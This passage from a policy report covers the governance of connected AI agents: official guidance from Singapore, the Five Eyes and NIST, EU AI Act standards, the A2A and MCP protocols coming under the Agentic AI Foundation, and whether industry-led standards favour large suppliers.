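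Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The employer can compile this for its own agent. For the other agents, it needs contracts that allow only known subcontractors, require notice of any change, and give it access to the relevant logs. Such terms would protect applicants better than an open search for the cheapest degree-checking agent, but the employer would lose much of the flexibility that makes such a search attractive.

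### Official guidance and its legal force

Singapore's media authority released a framework for governing agentic AI in 2026. That year, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Reid and colleagues recommend both documents for governing single agents, and they regard governing single agents as the starting point for governing connected ones. A company would still need rules for the connections between agents.

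The American initiative deals more directly with protocols between agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, its three priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and permissions by 2 April. It also planned sessions in April on barriers to adopting AI in healthcare, finance and education.

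The paper on identity considers whether existing login standards suit agents that run continuously and use several systems in sequence. Such agents raise questions about how to log their actions and withdraw their access partway through a task.

NIST's standards are voluntary. According to the commentary on Mondaq, they will become hard to avoid because customers will put them in contracts and lawyers will cite them as evidence of reasonable care. This has happened with other standards, but for NIST's it is still a forecast. If it proves correct, the data company could face a claim for ignoring a standard that required a currency, even though no statute mentioned a currency.

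| Legal force | Texts |
|---|---|
| In force | The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in states that have adopted it, and the AI Act's transparency rules |
| Binding from a later date | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems |
| Binding only after adoption | UNCITRAL's Model Law in a country that enacts it, and standard terms in a contract that includes them |
| Guidance | The Commission's guidelines, Singapore's framework, the Five Eyes paper and NIST's voluntary standards |

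Companies don't have to follow European technical standards, but if a company follows an officially recognised one, regulators presume that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues report that Europe's standards bodies aimed to finish the main drafts by the end of 2026. The drafts cover subjects including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that they would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

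### Who governs the protocols?

No government controls A2A or MCP. On 27 August 2026, the A2A project announced that the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, had accepted it as a "Growth Stage" project. The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, which already hosted A2A. The protocols the shop would use to reach its supplier and its stock database therefore now belong to the same organisation.

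A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. By the project's own account, more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and companies use it in supply chains and financial services.

The foundation looks after the protocol, not the contracts that agents make using it. If the ordering agent's messages all followed A2A, the shop would have no grounds to complain to the foundation about the price. Companies can make the protocol binding between themselves by requiring it in a contract.

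### Do industry-led standards favour large suppliers?

Companies that build agents learn early where connections fail, and can revise a protocol faster than a legislature can revise a law. An open protocol also helps small companies. Before A2A, companies whose agents used different software had to write new code to connect them. A small coffee supplier can now publish one Agent Card instead of building a separate connection for each customer. Without a common standard, it might have to join whichever closed system its largest customer preferred.

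But a company that is free to use a protocol may have little influence over it. Large suppliers can pay engineers to attend meetings, write proposals and maintain the code, while the coffee supplier probably can't. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud platforms, so many customers will use it with the settings those companies choose. Large suppliers can also sell what the protocol leaves out, such as identity checks and joint logs, so they may have less reason to add them to the free standard.

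The commentary on Mondaq describes NIST's support for open protocols as a strategic bet that the protocols will give American companies influence over agents worldwide. European or Asian companies could use the same protocols but have little say in their design.

So far there is no direct evidence that A2A's rules have put small suppliers at a disadvantage. Researchers could look for it by recording whose proposals the project accepts, what it costs a small company to comply, and how easily a customer can move an agent from one cloud platform to another. The foundation's neutrality is a good sign, but a few companies could still do most of the work.

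Handing the task to official standards bodies would not necessarily give small companies a greater say. Most of the European drafts were still confidential in early 2026, whereas anyone can read the A2A specification. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary coalitions and markets leave some gaps that governments may need to fill. Record sharing is a plausible example, because a company that expects to be found at fault has little reason to volunteer its logs. A law could require companies to keep records of agent-made contracts for a fixed period and disclose them in a dispute, but let industry choose the format.
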